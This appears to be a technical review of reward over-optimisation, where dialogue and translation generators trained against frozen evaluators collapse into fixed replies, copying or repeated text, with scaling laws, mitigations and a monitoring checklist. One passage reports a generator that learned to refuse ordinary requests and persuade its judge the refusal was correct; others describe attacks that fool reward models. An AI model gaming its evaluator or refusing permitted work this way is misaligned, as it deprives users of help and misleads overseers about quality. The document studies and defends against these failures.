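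Policy gradient is preferable when the evaluator returns only a score or depends on features that have no derivative. Yi and colleagues' evaluator uses such features, including a reply's dialogue act, length and name overlap. Policy gradient would have let them recompute these features for every sampled reply, so the generator could have learned to ask more questions or write longer replies. The evaluator would also have scored complete replies in which the generator chose each word based on its own earlier words. However, the gradient would have been noisier, and training would have required sampling many replies.

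Direct backpropagation makes most sense when sampling takes a lot of compute, the generator and evaluator share a vocabulary, and the evaluator is close to linear between the words the generator is choosing from. A developer can check for near-linearity by replacing one word in each of a few hundred replies and comparing the actual change in score with the change the gradient predicts.

For a present-day language model with a compatible reward model, DATC is a better way to use the gradient than direct backpropagation, because it requires little more computation than policy gradient and is less affected by errors in the gradient. Revising individual replies suits developers who can't retrain the generator or who need extra protection on a small number of difficult requests.

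## What happens when a generator is optimised against a frozen evaluator

A conversation evaluator is trained on replies written by people and existing chatbots, and it is reasonably accurate on similar replies. Training a generator against it moves the generator towards whatever scores highest, which may include replies unlike any in the evaluator's training data. A frozen evaluator is not updated on these new replies, so if it overrates one, it gives that reply the same high score at every update. If training continues, the evaluator score can keep rising after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall, which is called over-optimisation.

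### Noise and unfamiliar replies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper distinguishes two main causes.

One is random error. Suppose the evaluator score is a reply's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A reply with a very high score probably owes part of it to luck, so its expected quality is

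average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

The fraction equals the squared correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, a reply that scores one point above average is expected to be only a quarter of a point better than average. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so noise of this kind can't explain why quality falls.

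The other cause is that the evaluator's rules stop working outside its training data. Suppose the evaluator was trained on replies of 5 to 25 words, and the longer ones were better because they contained more information. It may learn that every extra word helps. That rule is accurate up to 25 words, but a generator that follows it will write 60-word replies, which score higher and bore the user. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to cause most of the fall in quality, and they had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

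### AutoJudge: useful for reranking, harmful as a reward

In *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) used the same evaluator, AutoJudge, for both reranking and training. They let five chatbots talk to copies of themselves, starting from 100 Twitter conversations, and paid people to rate the resulting 5,000 replies from 1 to 5. AutoJudge uses ADEM's formula without the reference reply.

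AutoJudge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.573. The correlation was still 0.544 when the evaluator had seen no replies from the chatbot under test, whereas ADEM's dropped sharply in a similar test.

For reranking, AutoJudge chose among the five chatbots' replies. People rated the resulting dialogues 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. With 100 dialogues per system, the 0.16 difference could be due to chance, but reranking did no visible harm.

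Deriu and Cieliebak then trained a generator by policy gradient with AutoJudge as the reward. Over 80 episodes, the total reward rose from 21.74 to 37.41, but many of the dialogues became incoherent or useless. Empty replies, repetitive replies and a single reply used for everything tended to score highly. The five chatbots had rarely or never produced such replies, so AutoJudge had not learned to score them low. The test on unseen chatbots did not reveal this problem because the chatbot left out of the training data was still a finished system that made ordinary mistakes.

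Adding artificial bad replies to AutoJudge's training data lowered its correlation with human judgments to 0.50 and did not help the generator. Deriu and Cieliebak conclude that learning to recognise some types of bad replies doesn't protect against the rest.

### Bad replies that outscore human ones

Some evaluators have obvious flaws before anyone trains a generator against them. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) altered replies that people had rated highly and checked how ADEM's scores changed. Removing the punctuation raised the score in 64% of cases. Reversing the word order left the average score at 2.75. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the original reply in 87% of conversations.

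ADEM also gave nearly everything a score close to 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Lowe and colleagues had noticed this and attributed it to ADEM's squared-error loss, which heavily penalises extreme predictions when they are wrong. When good replies score only slightly above average, a small error can rank a bad reply above them.

Deriu and colleagues looked for flaws in six evaluators by training BlenderBot, an open chatbot, against each one by policy gradient on three datasets. They did ten runs of 7,500 updates for each of the 18 combinations of evaluator and dataset. Among the highest-scoring runs, one per combination, BlenderBot had settled on a fixed reply in 13, on copying the conversation in three and on a template filled with words from the conversation in two.

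The table gives the results for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. USR appears three times because Deriu and colleagues tested its two parts separately as well as together. ATT is an automated Turing test, and BlenderLM uses BlenderBot's language-model probabilities.

| Evaluator | Human replies | BlenderBot before training | Strategy after training | Score of that strategy | Score for copying the context | Correlation with people |
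|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, context part | 0.928 | 0.440 | Copying with small changes | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.56 |
| USR, hidden-word part | 0.409 | 0.426 | Fixed reply | 0.505 | 0.811 | 0.14 |
| USR, combined | 7.904 | 4.951 | Template | 7.091 | 9.429 | 0.56 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | Fixed reply | 0.435 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.664 | Fixed reply | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.21 |
| BlenderLM | 0.183 | 0.096 | Fixed reply | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.20 |

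Five of the six strategies outscored human replies. The most extreme case was ATT, which scored a string of exclamations and mild swearing at 0.435 and human replies at 0.0006. ATT's scores already correlated poorly with human ratings, so its failure is not surprising. The context part of USR is a fairer test because its correlation with human ratings was 0.56, among the highest of the six. It still gave near-perfect scores to replies that repeated the user's own words.

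MAUDE's fixed reply, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", looks harmless in isolation, but it scored 0.99 in a conversation about waiting for a manager's decision.

Training did not always find the flaw that would have scored highest. Copying the context would have scored 0.811 on the hidden-word part of USR, but BlenderBot converged on a fixed reply that scored 0.505. In some runs, the collapse to a single reply was only partial. With ATT on DailyDialog, the most common reply appeared in about 55% of conversations.

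### The same translation for unrelated sentences

Translation models can collapse in the same way, even though the evaluator compares their output with a correct answer. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on likelihood, then fine-tuned them to raise one evaluator's score. For each sentence, beam search produced 12 candidate translations, and training shifted probability towards those that scored well. Like policy gradient, this method doesn't differentiate the evaluator.

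An English-to-German translation model was fine-tuned to maximise its score from BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It then translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same badly written German hotel review, and another 386 as a nearly identical one. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the correct translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. A German-to-English model fine-tuned against BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities, often repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

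The table shows how much each evaluator's score changed on English-to-German translation when another evaluator's score was at its peak. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

| Evaluator used in training | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | 0% | +1% | +5% | +4% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% | −397% |
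| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | −3% | 0% | +3% | +19% |

Models trained on BERTScore, COMET and UniTE did not collapse. Training on either COMET or UniTE also raised scores on the other, but this is weak evidence of better translation because both metrics start from the same pretrained language model and may share its flaws.

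Yan and colleagues trace BLEURT's hotel review to the training data, which contains many similar reviews. The translation model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT, which was trained partly on the same data, gave them high scores.

The damage also grew with the length of training. For translation into English, BLEURT's score peaked within 550 steps, and BLEU had fallen by only 1% to 7% by then. For the other directions, the peak came later and BLEU had fallen much further, by 51% after 1,400 steps for Finnish, 97% after 3,500 for Chinese and 100% after 5,750 for German. If the evaluator has a flaw that training can exploit, its score may keep rising for a long time, so it is risky to pick the version of the model with the highest evaluator score, as Yan and colleagues did.

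### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how quality rises and falls during optimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure the real quality of the resulting answers.

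They measured how far the generator had moved by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p_new/p_old) over the new generator's replies. If the new generator typically gives its own replies 7.4 times the probability that the original did, the divergence is log 7.4, or 2. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score relative to the starting point followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

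reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation sets in. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is α/(2β), or 2.5, and returns to zero when *d* is 5. The divergence *d*² for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 independent samples. Choosing among 15 gives a *d* of 1.33 and a gold score of 0.98. At these made-up but plausible values, ordinary reranking gets most of the benefit and stays far from the decline.

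Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The generator's size had little effect on the amount of over-optimisation. Penalising KL divergence during training stopped the generator earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

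*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on human preferences, so the problem persists without a separate reward model. For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which increasingly strong selection on an imperfect score must eventually lower quality.

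Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, they derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving the generator further from its starting point can't bring any more real improvement. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score closely followed √log M. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by only 40%, so collecting more ratings is a slow way to make an evaluator safe to optimise against. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well. The experiments used best-of-n and a related reweighting method, and did not involve training any generators.

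### Measurements with current reward models and judges

Over-optimisation still occurs with current models. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) ran PPO for 3,000 steps against several reward models, including ensembles that combine the scores of several models, and every run eventually over-optimised. Training against the paper's own reward model produced higher gold scores and delayed the decline.

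Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with language-model judges. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9, and judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate its grades. The researchers then trained three language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

When judges graded answers without reasoning first, most generators eventually got the top grade of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their grades from the gold model rose and then fell. The largest of these judges had an agreement of 0.88 with the gold model on existing answers, where 1 is perfect. With larger judges, the gold model's grades peaked higher and declined later, but every generator was over-optimised by the end. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

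Liu and colleagues read the answers of one generator trained against a judge that reasoned before grading, and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct. The gold model's grades had kept rising, so a developer who didn't read the answers would have thought the training had worked. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter generator beat the comparison model in about 90% of creative-writing tasks. A second automated judge is therefore not always an independent check.

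Both of these studies used reinforcement learning on sampled answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) did too, and its generator collapsed into short openers such as "Solution" because the judge marked them as correct.

### Do gradients find flaws faster than sampling?

Training by sampling can exploit a flaw in the evaluator only after the generator happens to produce an answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how much this matters by training a small language model on mathematics problems with seven different judges. They looked at 14 types of worthless answer, such as a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. They calculated each type's "exposure" by multiplying how often the generator produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

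In all 12 of the main runs where the generator exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. Rare flaws went unexploited for a while. The original generator produced worthless answers of these types only 19 times in 174,760, and three runs that started without extra examples of them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In the other main runs, Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the generator to give such answers some of the time.

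The soft-embedding gradient can push the generator towards a bad reply that it has never sampled in full. Suppose the evaluator gives a bad ten-word reply a very high score, and the generator gives each of its words a probability of 0.1. Sampling would produce the whole reply about once in 10 billion attempts. The gradient can raise the probability of all ten words slightly in a single update, because each word's gradient is scaled by that word's own probability of 0.1, not by the probability of the whole reply.

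This advantage has limits. Sampling can also approach the bad reply gradually if replies containing some of its words score better than average. The gradient may point away from a distant flaw, and it remains tiny for very improbable words.

Sai and colleagues started from a reply's sentence embedding and followed ADEM's gradient to an embedding that scored between 4.6 and 4.9. They then searched 470,000 Twitter replies for real sentences with similar embeddings, and the best of these scored 3.62 on average. Checking every sentence in the collection raised that average only to 3.93. The gradient therefore quickly reached scores that real text rarely does, and more than half of the gain disappeared when they switched to real sentences. The remaining gain did not reflect better replies either, since people gave the top-scoring sentences an average of 1.9 out of 5.

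However, ADEM is easy to exploit because, for a given context and reference, its score is a linear function of the reply's embedding. The gradient therefore always points in the same direction, and the score has no upper limit. Sai and colleagues also changed an embedding directly instead of training a generator.

Direct gradients seem to raise scores faster. *GRADE* and RGRL both reached higher rewards than policy gradient in the comparisons described earlier. If real quality depends mainly on how high the evaluator score is, a faster method will reach the point where quality starts to fall sooner. Gao and colleagues found roughly this when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, but they did not test direct gradients. To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same generator against the same frozen evaluator, once with direct gradients and once with policy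 gradient, and compare human ratings at equal evaluator scores.

### How much protection the cross-entropy term gives

Most of these collapses came from training on sampled replies or lists of candidates, often with nothing to keep the generator close to human text. Yi and colleagues' combined loss differs in both respects. Its cross-entropy term penalises the generator for giving the recorded replies low probability, but a simple calculation shows that this penalty can be surprisingly small.

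Suppose one degenerate reply gets the maximum score of 4 in every context, while the generator's usual replies score 2.12, the sum of the four shares of "yes" labels in the annotated data. Let the generator write the degenerate reply with probability *m* and otherwise behave as before. Every recorded reply becomes 1 − m times as likely, which adds −log(1 − m) to the cross-entropy loss. The average evaluator score rises by 1.88m. With an evaluator weight of 10, the combined loss changes by

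−log(1 − m) − 18.8m

The combined loss is lowest when m = 1 − 1/18.8, or 0.95, which means giving the degenerate reply 95% of the time. With a weight of 1, the figure is 47%, and with a weight below about 0.53, giving the degenerate reply no longer lowers the loss.

Teacher forcing makes the penalty for collapse much larger, because the generator has to move probability to the degenerate reply's words separately at each position, and each move adds to the penalty. An average reply has 23.2 positions. The table shows the best value of *m* for a weight of 10, assuming that the evaluator score rises in proportion to *m*.

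| Decoder input while the evaluator scores | Cross-entropy summed over the reply | Cross-entropy averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The reference reply's words | 0% | 95% |
| The generator's own words | 95% | 99.8% |

Yi and colleagues' equation sums the cross-entropy, and they probably used teacher forcing, so their system most likely had the only safe combination of the two settings. The variety of word pairs in their results did not change, which is consistent with this. A developer who averages the loss, as many programs do, or lets the decoder continue from its own words would lose most of this protection even at the same weight.

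These figures are a worst case, because a real evaluator may not give any single reply full marks in every context. But even if the reply scored 3, the best generator in the lower left cell would still use it 89% of the time.

Yan and colleagues ran the closest experiment. When they added the likelihood loss to their BLEURT training for English to German and increased its weight, the damage to the other evaluators' scores gradually disappeared. Results were best when BLEURT's share of the total weight was 0.4 or 0.6. This is encouraging, but BLEURT's scores lie mostly between 0 and 1 and its weight at those settings was at most 1.5 times that of the likelihood loss, whereas Yi and colleagues gave a weight of 10 to a score that can reach 4. A reference translation also restricts the output more than a recorded reply does, since a conversation can continue in many ways.

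KL penalties failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason for caution about relying on cross-entropy, because a KL penalty can resist strange replies more strongly. Suppose the original generator gave a degenerate reply a probability of one in 10 billion. Raising this to one half increases the KL divergence by 10.8 but the cross-entropy loss on the recorded replies by only 0.69. Cross-entropy penalises the generator for making recorded replies less likely, regardless of whether the new replies are sensible.

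Direct gradients can also cause a milder decline, without collapse into a fixed sentence. As described earlier, this happened in Jauregi Unanue and colleagues' translation models after step 1,200 and, on one benchmark, in Tejaswi and colleagues' guided answers after four gradient steps. With the combined loss, a gradual decline may be more likely than a dramatic one, and harder to notice, since the replies would still be varied and fluent. The evaluator that Yi and colleagues froze agreed with human judgements less closely than AutoJudge did. One pass through their training data at the smaller batch size would take 200,000 updates, whereas BlenderBot learned to repeat itself within 7,500.

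## Ways to stop a generator exploiting its evaluator

Developers can limit how far a generator moves from sensible text, or make its evaluator harder to exploit. In most published experiments, both approaches delay over-optimisation but don't prevent it, so a training run also needs checks that don't depend on the evaluator.

### Staying near recorded replies or near the original generator

The cross-entropy term in Yi and colleagues' combined loss pulls the generator towards recorded replies. Developers of today's language models usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the generator towards its original version, before fine-tuning. If p₀ is the original generator and p the current one, the KL divergence is the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the current generator's replies *y*. The same formula applies to the choice of a single word, so if the original gives "jazz", "chess" and "rain" probabilities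 of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.31.

The two training objectives are

cross-entropy anchor: minimise −log p(reference reply) − λ · E

KL anchor: maximise the average of r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the generator's own replies

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write the second objective this way in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where r(y) is the evaluator score and β is the strength of the penalty. Dividing the first objective by the evaluator weight λ gives the cross-entropy term a weight of 1/λ, so a λ of 10 roughly corresponds to a β of 0.1.

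Unlike cross-entropy, the KL penalty depends on how improbable a new reply was for the original generator. The generator that maximises the KL objective has

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

In the earlier example, a degenerate reply scores 4 and ordinary replies score 2.12. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the degenerate reply by exp(18.8), or about 146 million. Its probability rises to 1.4% if the original generator gave it one in 10 billion, and to 99% if the original probability was one in a million. With the cross-entropy anchor and a decoder that continues from its own words, its probability was 95% in both cases. A KL penalty therefore protects well against strange replies but poorly against bad ones that the original generator already writes now and then, such as "I don't know".

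The penalty's strength matters a great deal. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, and the gold model's scores became negative in their first round of training once the divergence passed about 200. A stronger penalty can also hold back real improvement. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, fine-tuned a Llama model against an ordinary reward model and had a language-model judge compare it with the original. The fine-tuned model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2% with β at 0.01, and won 52.5% and lost 40.3% with β at 0.02.

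The likelihood term in *∇-Reasoner* similarly anchors the revision of a single reply. The paper proves that, if text could vary continuously, adding random noise to the method's updates would produce replies from the same distribution as the best KL-penalised generator. But the published algorithm leaves out the noise, so it moves towards one high-scoring reply instead of sampling from that distribution.

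### Adding a likelihood loss or a second metric

Yan and colleagues tested two remedies for the collapse in which their translation model wrote the same hotel review for unrelated sentences. Adding the likelihood loss mentioned earlier gave more balanced results than early stopping alone. With the best weights for that loss, the metrics trained on human ratings improved while BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable. Stopping the BLEURT-only run before it collapsed improved those trained metrics more, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

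The second remedy was to train on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore preserved most of the word-level quality and raised COMET and UniTE scores. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised both scores by about 14.5%, but this is weaker evidence because COMET was part of the training objective and UniTE shares COMET's pretrained model.

Both combinations stopped the repetition. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of how often each sentence appeared in the output, which is highest when every sentence is different. For 3,003 test sentences, the maximum is log₂ 3003, or 11.55. The BLEURT-only model scored 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Both combinations scored 11.55, the same as the human translations. The measure can't detect subtler faults, such as different sentences that all contain the same stock phrase. No people rated the translations.

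### Stopping early and checking with another evaluator

Stopping early requires frequent checks against a measure of quality that the generator isn't training on. In a simulated experiment in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary run reached its best performance after only 50 steps.

A generator trained past its peak can be hard to recover. Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained their reward model and tried continuing each time from the latest generator, which had already over-optimised. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting again from the original generator worked much better. Developers should therefore save the generator often and go back to an earlier version when quality falls.

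A second automatic evaluator is an easy check, but it may share the first one's errors. Yan and colleagues found that BLEURT and BERTScore, which both use BERT-type models, correlated especially strongly with each other on translation into English, as did COMET and UniTE, which both use XLM-RoBERTa. If a pretrained model represents a good reply and a bad one with nearly the same vectors, any evaluator built on it will be poor at distinguishing them.

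These correlations don't prove that the errors are shared, because two accurate metrics would also agree. BERTScore fell sharply when training against BLEURT collapsed, so it detected the problem despite the similar pretrained model. Still, an evaluator with a different pretrained model and different training data is a safer choice.

Even unrelated evaluators' scores can be hard to interpret. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out judges from different model families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are closer to conversation. If two judges disagree this much, a fall in one judge's scores doesn't show whether quality has fallen, so people need to read and rate some of the replies.

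### Ensembles of evaluators

An ensemble averages several evaluators' scores, so a reply that exploits only one of them gains less. If J evaluators have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the ensemble's error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

This is the same as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8. Both 1.5 and 1.8 may be somewhat too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own errors look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

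Their mathematics also shows why an ensemble delays exploitation. When a developer picks the best of K replies, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

√(2v log K)

where *v* measures the spread of the ensemble's error and any offset common to all the replies is left out. Dividing *v* by 1.5 lowers this limit by 18%. Raising K from 15 to 58 brings it back to where it was.

In the most careful test, an ensemble of five reward models picked the best of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. It picked a correct answer for 10% of prompts, 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average. About 37% of prompts had a correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble missed most of the possible gain. More complicated ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than averaging them.

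Some developers penalize replies on which the evaluators disagree, on the theory that disagreement indicates unfamiliar replies. Bukharin and colleagues found that this works only in extreme cases. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.05 with real quality for ordinary replies and −0.70 for replies designed to fool one of the models. Disagreement is therefore more useful for detecting such replies than as part of the training loss.

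An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its evaluators share. If every evaluator gives a reply 3.5, the reply may deserve 3.5 or only 1. The scores would be identical, so Afrin and Shihab conclude that only outside evidence of quality can distinguish the two cases. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also warns that all members of an ensemble may make the same errors on unfamiliar replies.

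According to Afrin and Shihab, earlier research found that ensembles help more when their members differ before they learn from human preferences. Such ensembles are harder to build with soft embeddings, because every evaluator must use the generator's vocabulary. Evaluators from the same model family are the easiest to combine, but they are also the most likely to share errors. Each evaluator also needs its own backward pass.

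### Retraining a discriminator alongside the generator

A frozen evaluator never learns from the replies that fool it. López Zorrilla and colleagues avoided this by retraining their evaluator throughout. It is a discriminator that estimates the probability that a chatbot wrote a reply, and the generator is trained to lower that estimate.

They first trained the generator on cross-entropy for 50,000 updates and the discriminator for 1,000. They then repeated the following loop 200 times:

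1. Update the generator 35 times to lower the discriminator's output, with a top-2 softmax carrying the gradient.
2. Generate 5,000 replies and add them to a store of the generator's past replies.
3. Update the discriminator 40 times on equal numbers of human and stored replies, drawing recent ones more often.
4. Update the generator 50 times on cross-entropy, then store another 5,000 replies and retrain the discriminator again.

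The store keeps old replies so that the discriminator can still recognise them. Without it, the generator could return to a trick that had worked earlier. The learning rate for the first step was a tenth of the rate for cross-entropy, which also limited how much the discriminator could change the generator.

The two kinds of update have opposite effects in the sample replies. When asked the colour of the sky, one intermediate generator answered "the blue blue". After a round of updates against the discriminator, it answered "it's the red of the moon", which is more imaginative but wrong. The final generator answered "it's a beautiful blue sky".

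Ten people then chatted with the original and final generators for about 25 turns on average. Seven found the final one more varied and informative, and the two tied on coherence. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the generators were equally good, at least seven of ten people would prefer the final one 17% of the time. The final generator had also received 10,000 extra cross-entropy updates, and the experiment had no control generator that received the same updates without the discriminator.

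The loop doesn't remove the gap between soft embeddings and real words, because the discriminator trains only on replies made of real words, not on averaged word embeddings.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained a generator and a discriminator together by policy gradient, so the discriminator scored only real words. They updated the discriminator five times for each generator update. The generator also needed regular cross-entropy updates. Without them, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human replies, rose sharply within a few hours. Once the discriminator rejected everything the generator wrote, its scores gave no information about what a good reply looked like, and the generator had almost no chance of finding one at random.

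Their human evaluation was larger, with three judges for each of 200 items. The judges preferred the new generator's single replies in 62% of comparisons and the older system's in 18%. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. The older system reranked candidates to favour replies that fit their input, so it was a stronger baseline than a generator trained only with cross-entropy. These results are better evidence for retraining than the ten-person test, but neither experiment compared a retrained discriminator with a frozen one.

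### Why a conversation evaluator needs new ratings

A discriminator needs no human labels after the first round, because the developer always knows which replies came from the generator. A conversation evaluator predicts what people think of a reply, which is unknown for a new reply until someone rates it. Labelling all the generator's new replies as bad would turn the evaluator into a discriminator and penalize real improvements too.

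The two also reward different things. People write plenty of dull replies, so a generator can look human without being interesting. It can even do so without making sense in context. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell human replies from generated ones. Replies sampled at random from an ordinary generator fooled it 37% of the time, while replies from their best new generator fooled it 10% of the time. But a second classifier could tell the sampled replies from random human sentences only 68% of the time, compared with 95% for the new generator's replies. The sampled replies passed as human partly because they had little to do with the conversation.

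Wolf and colleagues tested retraining with new preference labels, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. In each of four rounds, the current generator produced two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model selected the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those selections. They then trained the generator against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

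Over-optimisation became milder with each round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods improved little after the third. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 labels was still much better than stopping after one round, so the benefit came partly from which replies were labelled, not just how many. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little at 70 million parameters but substantially at 160 million.

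Labels from people would probably help less, because people often disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices, whereas the gold model is consistent. The generator was also small, with 410 million parameters.

### Training the evaluator on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues reduced the need for new labels by training a second generator to find an evaluator's mistakes. This attacker earns a reward for replies that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If R₁ and R₂ are the two scores, the attacker maximises

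R₁ − λR₂, as long as R₁ is above the original generator's average

Here λ is the weight on the second model's score. The attacker found different weaknesses in three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

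The developers then add about 1,000 of these replies to the reward model's training data, each labelled as worse than an ordinary reply, and repeat the process once. The attacks target the evaluator's actual weaknesses, unlike the artificial bad replies that failed to protect AutoJudge. With real preference data, generators kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the new reward model as with the original. In the simulated experiment, however, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. It also misses any bad reply that both reward models score highly.

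Tamber and colleagues used simpler attacks that need no second generator. They misspelled or moved words, swapped in tokens chosen using the reward model's gradient, and inserted unrelated sentences. When an altered reply scored higher than the original, they penalized the reward model by the square of the difference. They also shifted the token embeddings slightly in the direction that increased the model's error, and trained the model to be correct on the shifted embeddings too.

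With all these methods combined, gradient-guided token swaps succeeded 65% of the time, down from 95%, and needed nearly three times as many edits on average. Inserted sentences raised a good reply's score in 0.03% of cases, down from 2.33%. But an attack that replaced words with plausible alternatives still succeeded 97% of the time. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another.

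The more robust reward model also produced a slightly better generator. With β at 0.02, a language-model judge preferred replies from the generator trained on it in 46.1% of comparisons, and replies from the generator trained on the ordinary reward model in 39.9%. The preferred generator also stayed closer to the original generator.

Of these methods, moving the embeddings comes closest to addressing the soft-embedding problem, because it trains the evaluator at points that match no real word. But the moves are small, while an average of two unrelated words can be far from both. A developer could instead train the evaluator directly on the generator's soft embeddings. The training target would be the evaluator's average score for words sampled from the same probabilities. This would need no new human ratings, but neither paper tests it.

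### A checklist for a fine-tuning run

Before training, developers should score deliberately bad replies: a fixed sentence, a copy of the user's words, an empty reply and a good reply with its words shuffled. If any of these outscores typical recorded replies, they should fix the evaluator first. They should also set aside a few hundred contexts for checks during training and save the generator at every check. The first few checks should come within the first 50 to 100 updates.

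The signs below for when to stop training are rules of thumb. A single bad reading may be noise, so waiting for a second is reasonable unless the replies have obviously collapsed.

| What to log | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Evaluator score for the soft embeddings, and for the words the generator actually outputs | The first rises while the second is flat or falling |
| Each of the evaluator's "yes" probabilities separately | One rises sharply while the others fall |
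| Score from an evaluator with a different pretrained model | It falls while the training evaluator's score rises |
| Disagreement between evaluators | It climbs well above its level for the original generator |
| Cross-entropy on recorded replies that are not in the training data | It jumps, or keeps rising from check to check |
| KL divergence from the original generator | It speeds up without any gain in human ratings |
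| Share of the most common reply, distinct word pairs, reply length and overlap with the context | The most common reply doubles its share, or another measure moves far outside its original range |
| Blind human comparisons with the original generator's replies | People prefer the original, or prefer the new generator less than at the previous check |

If the other measures conflict, the human comparisons should take priority. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. About 400 comparisons reduce it to 5 points. Someone should also read about 50 replies at each check, because a new way of exploiting the evaluator may not show up in the logged metrics.

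After stopping training, developers can go back to the saved generator that people liked best. To continue, they can have people rate the replies that the evaluator scored too highly, add these ratings to all the earlier ones, retrain the evaluator and start again from the original generator.
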